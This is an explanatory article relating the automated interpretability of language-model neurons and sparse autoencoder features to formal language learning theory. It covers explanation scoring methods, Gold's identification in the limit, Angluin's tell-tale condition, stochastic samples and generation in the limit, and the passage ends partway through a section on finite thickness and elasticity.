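# Can a neuron's function be identified from the text examples that activate it?

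## Neurons, activating examples and the set of texts that fire a unit

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token it computes many thousands of internal numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers stand for. In one common method, a researcher picks one number, runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages where the number is high, and writes down what they have in common. If the passages all concern reinforcement learning, the researcher might propose that the number tracks the vocabulary of that subject.

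Since the 1960s, mathematicians who study language learning have asked when a learner can identify an unknown language from sample strings. They have proved that this is possible for some kinds of language but not for others. The texts that strongly activate a neuron can be treated as a language in this sense, and an explanation of the neuron as a guess at that language. Whether the guess can be right, and what it would take to know that it is, are then partly mathematical questions.

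### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer an attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each vector separately. The neurons sit in the MLP. Each one turns the vector at the current token into a single number, its activation. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the formula as

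a = SiLU(u · z) × (v · z)

Here z is the vector that enters the MLP at that token, u and v are two lists of weights that belong to the neuron, and SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero for strongly negative inputs and near the input itself for large positive ones. The model has 14,336 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. The product can be positive or negative, so Choi and colleagues describe the two directions separately. One of their neurons is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".

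Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to explain briefly. The most common solution is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that takes the model's activation vector x at some layer and computes a much longer vector f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The SAE then reconstructs x from f. It is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping few entries of f active. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *DECODE* that typically under 1% of entries are active for any one input. Each entry of f is called a feature, and a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

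For the purpose of explanation, a neuron and an SAE feature are the same kind of object, a rule that assigns a number to each token of a text. "Unit" here means either one.

### From activating examples to a scored rule

Researchers first inspected units by hand. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4 and had it explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and kept, for each neuron, the 20 with the highest activations. GPT-4 acted as the explainer: it received those texts with the neuron's activation beside each token and wrote a short description. A separate run of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the description and some scoring texts,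 and predicted the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s, pooled over all the tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means that the simulated values match the true ones up to scale and offset, and 0 means no linear relation.

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, measured on a mix of top-activating and random texts.

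Today's pipelines keep the order of these steps and change most of the parts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collect SAE activations over 10 million tokens of web text. They show Llama 3.1 70B forty activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and they sample those examples from the whole range of activation strengths because the strongest ones alone give rules that miss weaker firings. They also changed the test. In their view an explanation should work as a binary classifier that separates texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it does not, and two of their scores measure this directly:

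- In detection, a scorer model reads the explanation and a plain excerpt and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, some tokens of the excerpt carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are ones that the explanation describes.

Each score is an accuracy, with chance at about 0.5. In one comparison, the median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. The two scores can differ widely for the same feature. One feature, which the explainer described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The description was useful for picking out the right tokens but gave almost no help in telling which passages contained an active one.

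*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses much the same procedure as earlier work. The explainer receives up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. A second model then predicts whether the feature fires on up to 50 active and 50 random inactive excerpts, each containing a target token and at most 32 tokens before it. Some researchers now work without examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a feature from its direction in activation space, but they too say that explanation still relies primarily on observing behaviour from outside.

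These scores may overstate how good an explanation is. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAE features and their explanations. According to Neuronpedia, inactive excerpts have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as active ones. Chen reconstructed the highlights and found an average of 3.6 on inactive excerpts and 1.9 on active ones. A rule that ignored the explanation and only compared the number of highlights with the number placed on inactive excerpts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the explanation reached 0.838. Chen does not find that published rankings of features are wrong, but a high score on such items is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

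### The firing set

To compare explanations with languages, one needs a definite set of texts. Let Σ be the model's vocabulary of tokens and Σ* the set of all finite strings of tokens. For a string w, let a(w) be the unit's activation on the last token of w. Choose a threshold θ. The firing set of the unit is

L = { w in Σ* : a(w) ≥ θ }

An activating example is then a member of L, and an explanation is a proposal about which strings belong to L. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use a similar definition in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat an explanation E as the set of strings it describes, and interpret it to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero on exactly those strings.

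The firing set depends on the threshold θ. Suppose a unit responds weakly to every "stop" and strongly to "stop" after "don't". With a low θ, the firing set contains every text that ends in "stop", and with a high θ, only the texts that end in "don't stop". Both sets come from the same activation function, and neither is the true set for the unit. Some pipelines instead use a relative threshold, such as 0.3 of the highest activation in the excerpt. Whether a token counts as active may then depend on words that come after it, so a relative threshold does not define a set of strings.

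Left-to-right models have a property that makes data about L very plentiful. Attention at a token reaches only that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the third token of a text is the same whatever follows. One run over a text of n tokens therefore gives the unit's value on n different strings, namely the text's n prefixes. Take a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't", treat each word as one token, and run "Please don't stop now" through the model:

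| String | In the firing set? |
|---|---|
| Please | no |
| Please don't | no |
| Please don't stop | yes |
| Please don't stop now | no |

Theorists call examples marked as inside or outside a language labelled data, and examples that come only from inside it positive data. A ten-million-token corpus gives ten million labelled strings for every unit in the model. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, about 10,000 of those strings are positive and 9,990,000 are negative. Paulo and colleagues found that most features fire less often than that. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on the sample and so had no positive examples.

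Very little of this reaches the explainer, since forty excerpts of 32 tokens make only 1,280 tokens. The excerpts contain some negative labels, because an unmarked token next to a marked one in effect identifies a string on which the unit stayed below the threshold. The 2023 format even listed a value for every token. But each label belongs to the whole prefix, which can run to 256 tokens in the setup of Paulo and colleagues, and the excerpt omits most of that prefix. Passages in which the unit stays silent throughout make up most of the negative evidence, but they are used only in scoring, and then only as a small random sample. The explainer therefore works from close to purely positive data, although the model has already produced labelled data without extra computation.

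The formal literature has similar labels. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) studies learning from strings in a language, where each prefix is labeled with whether it is itself in the language and which next symbols could still lead to a string in the language. The paper notes that these labels can give a learner some information about negatives even though every full string is positive.

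### Three questions about a unit

People who ask what a neuron does may want any of three things, and the evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Someone explaining a unit may want to predict its activity on typical text. Correlation, detection and fuzzing scores all measure this, each on its own mixture of excerpts. A rule can score well and still be wrong in cases that seldom appear in typical text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a neuron, found by the OpenAI team, that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and reports that an explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high score. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, uses a similar unit to show both this mistake and the opposite one, in which the rule "stop after don't" is too narrow because the unit also fires after "won't". The first rule describes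 a superset of L, and the second describes a subset.

Exact identification is stricter, because the set that the explanation describes must equal L, even on strings that no corpus contains. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The 2023 scoring set held ten texts, five with top activations and five random. The error shows only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one text in a thousand contains it, the wrong explanation goes undetected 99.5% of the time.

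Huang and colleagues then tested 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, using sentences built to expose both kinds of error. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure. Because the original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, a correlation would be hard to detect, so the error rates are more informative.

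The third question is what the rest of the model uses the unit for. Even complete knowledge of L would not answer it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and its firing set would be the same in both cases. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. Evidence about a unit's role has to come from intervening on the unit or examining what it connects to.

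The word "function" covers both sides of this last distinction. In the mathematical sense, a unit's function is the mapping from strings to activations, and L is a simplified version of that mapping. In the everyday sense, it is the unit's job. Theorems on language learning apply only to the mathematical sense. Most concern exact identification, and a later branch of the theory deals with approximate prediction.

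### Regular and context-free languages

In formal language theory, a language is any set of strings, and theorists classify languages by the machinery needed to describe them. The simplest standard machine is the finite automaton. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a set F of accepting states, and a start state q₀. The automaton processes a string one symbol at a time and accepts it if it finishes in a state from F. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its strings.

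The "don't stop" neuron, idealised, has a regular firing set, and three states are enough for it:

- State 0, the start, means that nothing relevant has just occurred.
- State 1 means that the last token was "don't" or "can't".
- State 2, the only accepting state, means that the last token was "stop" and the automaton was in state 1 before it.

From any state, "don't" or "can't" leads to state 1. From state 1, "stop" leads to state 2. Every other transition leads to state 0. Any unit that responds to a word after a fixed word works this way. So does any unit whose firing depends only on the last k tokens, for some fixed k, though the automaton may then need a great many states.

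A language can also be described by a grammar, a set of rules that generate its strings. The rules replace placeholders until only tokens remain. For the same neuron, the rules are S → x S, S → don't T, S → can't T and T → stop, where x stands for any token. Starting from S, they can produce "please S", then "please don't T", then "please don't stop". Each rule here produces one token followed by at most one placeholder, and grammars restricted in this way generate only regular languages.

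A context-free grammar drops the restriction and lets a single placeholder turn into any sequence of tokens and placeholders, so a rule can put material on both sides of a placeholder. For example, suppose a unit fires whenever every bracket opened so far has been closed. If x now stands for any token other than a bracket, three rules generate the unit's firing set: S → (nothing), S → x S, and S → ( S ) S. The last rule always creates an opening bracket together with the bracket that closes it.

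No finite automaton accepts this set. An automaton with k states must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets between 0 and k, say i and j, because there are k + 1 such numbers and only k states. If i closing brackets follow, the automaton must accept both strings or reject both, although only the one with i opening brackets is balanced. Recognising such languages requires a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack to store symbols. If nesting never goes deeper than some fixed limit, a finite automaton can keep count.

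Both examples are realistic. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with most of the weights held at zero, and found activations that matched "tokens following a single quote" and "depth of list nesting". The depth signal was an average of an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. It weakens as a list gets longer, which the grammar does not capture, and the model makes mistakes on long lists.

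Even when every prefix is labelled, a small automaton that fits the labels can be hard to find. An automaton with a separate state for each prefix always fits, but it only stores the examples. Dumitru and colleagues proved that finding the smallest automaton that fits is NP-complete even when the data are all the prefixes of a single string of zeros and ones, so no known method solves every such case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. The proof relies on strings constructed to be hard, and the labels of a real unit on ordinary prose may well be easier.

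Researchers already use some explanations that are formal objects of this kind. A "surrogate" is any readable object, such as a sentence, pattern, automaton, grammar or program, that someone offers as a predictor of a unit's firing. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) converts a neuron into a graph whose predictions a researcher can compare with the real activations. A later version, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, outputs collections of short token sequences with wildcards, and any finite collection of these describes a regular language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses syntax like that of regular expressions, the usual notation for regular languages, but adds elements that match by meaning, so its descriptions fall outside the regular class.

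### Translating units into languages

The classical theorems on language learning do not mention neurons. To apply them to single units is an argument by translation, and it is only as good as the match between the terms:

| In interpretability | In the theory of language learning |
|---|---|
| The model's vocabulary | The alphabet |
| A text up to and including one token | A string |
| The firing set of the unit | The target language |
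| Activating examples | Positive data |
| The explainer, human or machine | The learner |
| The surrogate | The learner's guess |
| The firing sets the explainer is prepared to consider | The hypothesis class |
| Running a chosen text through the model | A membership query: is this string in the language? |
| A text on which surrogate and unit disagree | A counterexample |

Both halves of the translation have precedents. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys work that treats whole transformers as recognisers of formal languages. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation of a single neuron as a set of strings. Combining these ideas requires no new mathematics. The thresholded unit is the recogniser, and its explanation is a guess at the language it recognises.

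The match is inexact in some respects, one of which is text length. A real model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, so every firing set is finite, and every finite set is regular because an automaton can list its members. In practice that list could be far too long to use, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of length ten alone. The classical results become informative when one treats the unit's pattern as if it extended to texts of any length, which is an idealisation.

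The hypothesis class is a harder problem. Nearly every theorem begins by fixing a class of languages that contains the target, but an explainer that writes free English does not specify one. The transformer architecture does not determine one either. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that transformers with infinitely precise numbers can simulate finite automata, pushdown automata and even Turing machines, the most general model of computation. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) recounts proofs that, under other assumptions, transformers cannot recognise balanced brackets of two types, or even tell whether a string contains an even number of ones, which a two-state automaton can do. A researcher who wants a guarantee about a unit therefore has to assume a class of firing sets and justify it with something other than the activating examples.

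## When positive examples cannot settle which language is being shown

The mathematical study of language learning developed around E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper, "Language identification in the limit". Gold was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak. Children hear many correct sentences and few that anyone marks as incorrect. An explainer that reads only activating examples has the same kind of evidence, so Gold's results apply to it fairly directly.

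### Gold's model

In *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) presents the model as a game. A teacher picks a language L from a class that the learner knows, then shows strings from L one at a time, without end. The teacher may show the strings in any order and repeat them, but must eventually show every string of L. After each string, the learner names a language in the class and gets no feedback on the guess.

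The learner identifies L in the limit if, for every such presentation of L, there is a step after which its guess is correct and never changes. It identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class. This standard is lenient because the learner may make any finite number of wrong guesses, take any finite number of steps, and need not know that its guess is final. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, note that in general no procedure can decide whether the learner has reached its final guess.

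Identifiability is a property of a class of languages rather than of a single language, because a learner that always names L identifies L without reading any examples. Asking whether a neuron's firing set can be identified is therefore meaningful only after we specify the hypothesis class, which is the collection of firing sets the neuron might have.

Some classes are easy to learn. If the class contains exactly the finite languages, the learner can guess the set of strings it has seen so far. Once every string in L has appeared, the guess is right and stays right, although the learner can never rule out another new string. Some classes of infinite languages are easy too. Shafer gives the example of the sets that contain every natural number except one. The learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one not yet shown, and it is wrong only until every number below the missing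 one has appeared.

### Lists of bounded and unbounded length

A unit that fires on lists might fire only on lists of up to n items, or it might fire on lists of any length. If we write every list item as the same token a, a list of k items is the string aᵏ. The limited unit's firing set is then Lₙ = {a, aa, …, aⁿ}, and the unlimited unit's is L∞ = {a, aa, aaa, …}. All of these languages are regular. A finite automaton needs three states to recognize L∞ and n + 2 states to recognize Lₙ, because for Lₙ it has to count the items.

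Both kinds of unit are plausible. For example, Gao and colleagues found a list-depth signal that fades, and a unit that fires only when this signal is above a threshold would stop firing beyond some length.

Suppose someone proposes a learner for the whole family (L∞ and every Lₙ). An adversary acting as the teacher can defeat it as follows.

1. The adversary shows a, over and over. If the learner never guesses L₁, the adversary never stops. The sequence a, a, a, … is a valid presentation of L₁, so the learner has failed on L₁.
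2. If the learner does guess L₁, the adversary switches to aa and repeats that. Since a has already appeared, the sequence would be a valid presentation of L₂ if it went on like this for ever. A learner that never guesses L₂ has therefore failed on L₂.
3. When the learner guesses L₂, the adversary switches to aaa, and so on. At stage n it repeats aⁿ until the learner guesses Lₙ, and then moves to stage n + 1.

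If the adversary stays at some stage n forever, the learner fails on Lₙ. If the adversary passes through every stage, it shows every string in L∞ and nothing else, which is a valid presentation of L∞. But the learner guesses L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on in turn, so it changes its guess infinitely often and fails on L∞. The learner fails in both cases, so no learner can identify the whole family.

The argument does not depend on the learner's computing power or memory, and the adversary never shows a false example. No learner can identify all regular languages from positive data, because it would then also identify this family. The same is true of the context-free languages, which include every regular language. Gold's own theorem covers any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

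Shafer proves that theorem in a different way, which makes the cause of the failure easier to see. If a learner identifies L∞, there must be some finite sequence of lists after which no further list from L∞ can change its guess. Otherwise a teacher could make it change its guess for ever while showing only members of L∞. Let m be the length of the longest list in that sequence. If the true firing set is Lₘ, the teacher can open with the same sequence, and the learner will stay with L∞ permanently. Shafer calls this error over-generalisation. New examples cannot correct it, as they can correct a guess that is too small, because every example is consistent with a guess that is too large.

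The same problem arises with infinite sets, so the finite size of the sets Lₙ is not the cause. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) make a similar argument about infinite sets of integers, some of which have a lowest number and extend upwards while others extend in both directions. Each time the learner guesses that the set begins at the lowest number shown so far, the adversary shows a lower one.

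An explainer faces the same ambiguity if it receives forty activating excerpts in which the longest list has 12 items. In Gold's setting, the excerpts fit L₁₂, L₁₃ and L∞ equally well, and a thousand more lists of 12 items or fewer would not distinguish them. An explainer that writes "fires on list items" has chosen L∞ based on assumptions about units in general.

### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are identifiable from positive data. The central definition, as Sato (1995), in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages*, gives it, concerns a language L and a class C. A finite set T is a tell-tale of L within C if T ⊆ L and there is no language L′ in C with

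T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

In words, T is a finite sample of L that does not fit into any smaller language of the class.

Angluin's theorem applies to a class of languages if they can be numbered so that a program can decide, for any number i and any string, whether the string belongs to language i. A computable learner can identify such a class from positive data if and only if some program, given any i, prints all the members of a tell-tale of language i. The program need not indicate when it has printed the last member.

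In the list family, {aⁿ} is a tell-tale of Lₙ because every language in the family that contains aⁿ contains all of Lₙ. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of lists has a longest member, aᵐ, and Lₘ contains the whole set but is smaller than L∞. The lack of a tell-tale for this one language makes the whole family unidentifiable from positive examples.

Shafer's proof uses sequences of strings that fix a learner on a language L. The condition is necessary because the strings in such a sequence must form a tell-tale of L. If they all belonged to a smaller language L′ in the class, a teacher presenting L′ could begin with them, and the learner would wrongly stay on L.

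The tell-tale condition is sufficient because the learner can go through the numbered languages and name the first one that contains every string so far and whose tell-tale, as far as the program has printed it, has already appeared. The learner rejects a candidate that lacks some string of the target when that string arrives. It also eventually rejects any candidate that contains the whole target plus other strings, because that candidate's complete tell-tale can never appear. If it did, the target would be a smaller language in the class that contained the tell-tale, which the definition of a tell-tale rules out.

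Once the tell-tale aⁿ has appeared, it is safe to guess Lₙ, because if the target is larger, a later string will fall outside Lₙ and show that the guess is wrong. The tell-tale does not prove the guess right, since the target may still be Lₙ₊₁ or L∞.

Whether positive examples can identify a language depends on which other languages are in the class. Without L∞, the family is identifiable, and the learner only has to keep track of the longest list so far. A class consisting of L∞ and L₁ to L₁₀ is also identifiable, because a list of 11 items is then a tell-tale of L∞. A researcher with independent reasons to think that a unit that handles 11 items handles any number could therefore rely on positive examples. Gold's theorem also doesn't apply to some less artificial classes of regular languages.

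### Labelled examples

Gold also studied a presentation in which the teacher goes through all strings over the alphabet, in any order, and marks each as inside or outside the target. The learner can then succeed with a very simple rule, which is to list all the candidates and always guess the first one that agrees with the data so far. Horning (1969) describes this rule in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, using Gold's name for it, identification by enumeration.

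Suppose the target is candidate number 500. Each of the 499 candidates before it either is the same language or differs from the target on at least one string, whose label will eventually arrive and eliminate the candidate. After at most 499 eliminations, the learner reaches a correct guess and keeps it. With positive examples alone, the learner can get stuck on an earlier candidate that contains every string in the target plus others, because no example will ever eliminate it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) also describes this problem.

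As Sato notes, the rule works for every numbered class of the kind in Angluin's theorem. These classes include the regular languages and the context-free languages.

Treating a unit's activation function as a language shows even more directly why labels help. Shafer points out that a function f can be treated as the language of all pairs (x, f(x)). For a unit, each pair is a text and its activation, so no threshold is needed. If two functions are defined on the same texts, the pairs of one can never form a proper subset of the pairs of the other. No candidate is therefore smaller than the target in the sense of Angluin's definition, so even the empty set is a tell-tale and over-generalisation cannot occur.

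Even with labels, a learner cannot always tell when it has finished. In the list family, it can be certain of Lₙ once it knows that aⁿ is inside the language and aⁿ⁺¹ is outside, but no finite number of labels can establish L∞. If the class contains all regular languages, the learner can never be certain, because adding or removing a single unseen string turns one regular language into another that fits the same data.

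Enumeration is also too slow to be practical. Horning found that there are 2^(NT(N+1)) finite-state grammars in a standard form with N placeholders and T tokens. With three placeholders and two tokens, that is about 17 million. With three placeholders and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number has more than 181,000 digits. Many of these grammars generate the same language, but that hardly reduces the search. Horning's program needed extra pruning rules to handle grammars with three placeholders in a few minutes on a mainframe of the time.

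The prefix labels that explainers seldom see are the kind of data that removes Gold's obstacle. But Gold's teacher eventually labels every string, while a corpus contains only some of them. If no text in the corpus has a list longer than 30 items, L₃₀ and L∞ fit all the labels equally well, even if there are ten million labels. A researcher can test the difference by running the model on a list of 31 items, but that is an experiment rather than passive observation.

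### Finite context windows

Gold's negative theorem does not strictly apply to any real unit, because L∞ does not exist in practice. Context windows are finite, so real firing sets are too, and the class of finite languages is identifiable from positive data.

What the objection gains is very little. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and the number of possible strings is still

50,257 + 50,257² + … + 50,257¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁴.

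Even if a neuron fires on only one string in a billion, its firing set L has about 10⁴⁸⁰⁵ members. A learner that considers every finite set possible has to see all of them, because the only tell-tale of L is L itself. Any subset T that leaves out a member of L is itself a finite language in the class. It contains all of T and is smaller than L, so T is not a tell-tale.

Until the learner has seen every member of the language, it can do no better than list the examples so far, and it cannot use that list to predict anything about new text. Labeling strings as in or out of the language does not solve this problem if every set of strings is a candidate, because the label of one string then carries no information about any other. A ten-million-token corpus provides labels for at most 10⁷ of the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ strings.

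The list family is easier to learn because it is a much narrower class. With a window of 1,024 tokens, it runs from L₁ to L₁₀₂₄, and the adversary has to stop at the last stage. The tell-tale of L₁₀₂₄ is a single text, a list that fills the whole window. If the target is L₁₀₂₄, a learner that bases its guess on the longest list seen so far will be wrong until that text appears and right afterwards. The finite window therefore makes identification possible in principle, but it requires a text that is unlikely to appear in an ordinary corpus, so the practical difference is small.

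### Random samples

A more substantial objection is that Gold's adversary picks strings to mislead the learner based on its guesses, whereas a corpus does not react to the explainer. If the examples are random draws from the firing set, a string's absence is evidence that it is not in the set.

Suppose that for a unit with firing set L∞, a random activating example is a list of k items with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and that for Lₙ the proportions are the same but stop at n. If m examples all have n items or fewer, they favour Lₙ over L∞ by a factor of

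1 / (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵐ.

For n = 5 and 100 examples, the factor is about 24. For n = 12 and 40 examples, it is 1.01, which is practically no evidence. Reaching a factor of 24 with n = 12 requires about 13,000 examples.

Horning turned this idea into a theorem for unambiguous context-free grammars. The assumptions are:

- Each candidate grammar has probabilities attached to its rules, so it determines how often every string occurs.
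- Each grammar has a known prior probability of being the right one.
- The examples are independent draws from the right grammar.

Horning's procedure guesses the grammar G that maximizes the prior P(G) multiplied by the probabilities G gives to all the examples. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that generate the same strings with the same probabilities as the source of the examples. For every ε > 0, the probability that the procedure guesses any other grammar is below ε for all sufficiently large samples. The choice of priors hardly affects the result in the limit. Horning regarded the independence of the examples as the strong assumption, but the result only requires that the relative frequencies of the strings converge in the right way.

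*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) describes a learner that needs only a computable lower bound on the probability of each string in each language, rather than the exact probability. The learner still requires independent draws. With probability one, it identifies any language in a suitably numbered family, provided a program can decide whether a given string belongs to a given language in that family.

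A short proof in the thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* shows that, when each language comes with a fixed distribution, a learner can in effect make its own negative labels if it knows how rare a member can be. Take the members of L among the first n strings in some fixed ordering of all strings, and let p be the probability of the rarest. After m draws, the chance that at least one of these members has not appeared is at most n(1 − p)ᵐ. The learner waits until this bound is below 2⁻ⁿ, then treats any of the n strings that has not appeared as lying outside L. The error probabilities have a finite sum over n, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the learner makes only finitely many mistakes with probability one. It may need many examples. If a string makes up one in a million activating examples, a 99% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 4.6 million examples.

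Random sampling does not help a learner that knows nothing about the probabilities. Angluin proved this in a 1988 report, *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*. If the learner must succeed with probability one for every distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the members of the language L, it can identify only classes that were already identifiable from Gold's presentations.

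In the list family, an adversary can defeat the learner by choosing how often each list appears. If the target is L₁, the learner must guess L₁ with probability at least 0.9 after some number m₁ of draws. The adversary makes all longer lists so rare that the chance of drawing one in the first m₁ draws is below 0.1. It then fixes the ratio between a and aa. If the target is L₂ with that ratio, the learner must guess L₂ with probability at least 0.9 after some larger number m₂ of draws, so the adversary makes lists of three or more items rare enough that the chance of drawing one in the first m₂ draws is also below 0.1. Continuing in this way produces a distribution on L∞ under which, for every n, the learner guesses Lₙ after mₙ draws with probability at least 0.8. The probability that it settles on L∞ is therefore less than one.

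Neurons fall somewhere between these cases. Each possible firing set has a definite distribution, which is the corpus restricted to that set. If a researcher could calculate a lower bound on how often each text occurs, one of Kapur and Bilardi's assumptions would hold, but others would not. A string that never occurs in the source of the corpus has probability zero, so its absence is not evidence of whether the neuron would fire on it. Strings from the same document are prefixes of one another, so they are far from independent. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) extends results of this kind to many Markov chains and other dependent sequences, again under assumptions about computability, but its algorithms identify a probability model of the data.

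Using the top-activating texts as examples makes the problem worse, because they are not a random sample of the firing set. Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Paulo and colleagues do, is closer to what the theorems assume. None of these limit theorems gives a usable sample size for a chosen accuracy, which is a question for the theory of probably approximately correct learning.

### Generating new members

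Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's way of presenting examples but changed the task. After each example, their learner has to produce a string that belongs to the target and has not yet appeared. It generates from the target in the limit if all its outputs are correct from some step onwards. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, whatever order the adversary chooses for the examples. The infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages can each be listed this way, although neither class can be identified from positive data.

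*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how the algorithm works. At step n, it goes through the numbered candidates and keeps those that contain all the examples so far and are subsets of every candidate already kept. It then outputs an unseen string from the last kept candidate whose number is at most n. Once n is large enough, the target is among the kept candidates and every candidate kept after it is a subset of the target, so the output is correct even though the algorithm has not identified which candidate is the target.

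A variant of the list family shows that a generator can succeed without identifying the language. Let Mₙ be the set of texts that begin with any ordinary prose and end in a list of at most n items, and let M∞ be the set with no limit on the length of the list. All of these sets are infinite. M∞ has no tell-tale, for the same reason as before, so the family is not identifiable. Yet a generator that writes some new prose and adds one list item is right every time from the first step, so it can produce activating texts indefinitely without containing any information about n.

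Generation remains easier than identification even when there are only finitely many candidate languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider two languages, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A learner can identify the language in the limit by guessing the even-length language until an odd-length string appears, then switching. But no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, because the adversary can withhold odd-length strings for an arbitrarily long time. A generator that outputs only unseen even-length strings is correct immediately for either language. They prove that for any finite collection of infinite languages, some fixed number of distinct examples is enough for generation.

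A natural way to test an explanation is to have a language model write new texts that fit it, then check whether the unit fires on them. An explanation can pass this test and still be too narrow. For example, "a single list item after prose" would pass perfectly for a unit that fires on lists of any length, although it leaves out most of what the unit responds to.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this weakness in their own algorithm, which may end up generating from ever thinner parts of the target. Later researchers asked what happens if the generator must also cover the target. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier work showing that, from positive examples alone, a generator can eventually cover all unseen members of the target, and nothing else, only if the collection of languages satisfies Angluin's tell-tale condition. With negative examples as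 well, it can do so for every countable collection.

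## Restricted kinds of firing pattern that positive examples do identify

Gold's theorem applies to classes that contain every finite language and at least one infinite one, so it does not apply to many narrower classes. For example, if a researcher knows that a unit's firing depends only on the last two tokens of a text, activating examples alone are enough to recover its firing set in the limit. The researcher has to learn this from something other than activating examples, which usually cannot show that an assumed class is wrong.

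### Finite thickness and finite elasticity

Angluin also showed in 1980 that finite thickness guarantees convergence. A class of languages has finite thickness if every string belongs to only finitely many of its languages.

To see why this is enough, take a language L in such a class and any string s in L. Only finitely many languages in the class contain s, so only finitely many of those are proper subsets of L. For each such subset, pick a string in L that it lacks. These strings, together with s, form a tell-tale of L. Lange and colleagues describe a learner that uses the condition directly. After n examples, it guesses the intersection of those languages among the first n candidates that contain every example so far. The first example limits the candidates to a finite number, and later examples eliminate any that do not contain the whole target. The target is never eliminated because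 it contains every example, so the intersection eventually equals the target.

One class with finite thickness consists of the languages described by expressions that only join parts in sequence or repeat a part one or more times. Every token in such an expression appears at least once in every string it describes. An expression that fits a ten-token string has at most ten tokens, so only finitely many languages in the class contain that string. If parts can instead repeat zero or more times, they may be missing from the string, and this argument fails. Angluin proved that the resulting class is not identifiable from positive data if the alphabet has at least two symbols.

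Finite elasticity is a weaker condition that still guarantees convergence. A class has infinite elasticity if there are an endless sequence of strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and an endless sequence of its languages L₁, L₂, … such that, for every n,

Lₙ contains w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ but not wₙ.

A class of languages has finite elasticity if a teacher cannot go on forever presenting strings in which each new string rules out a language in the class that fitted all the earlier ones.

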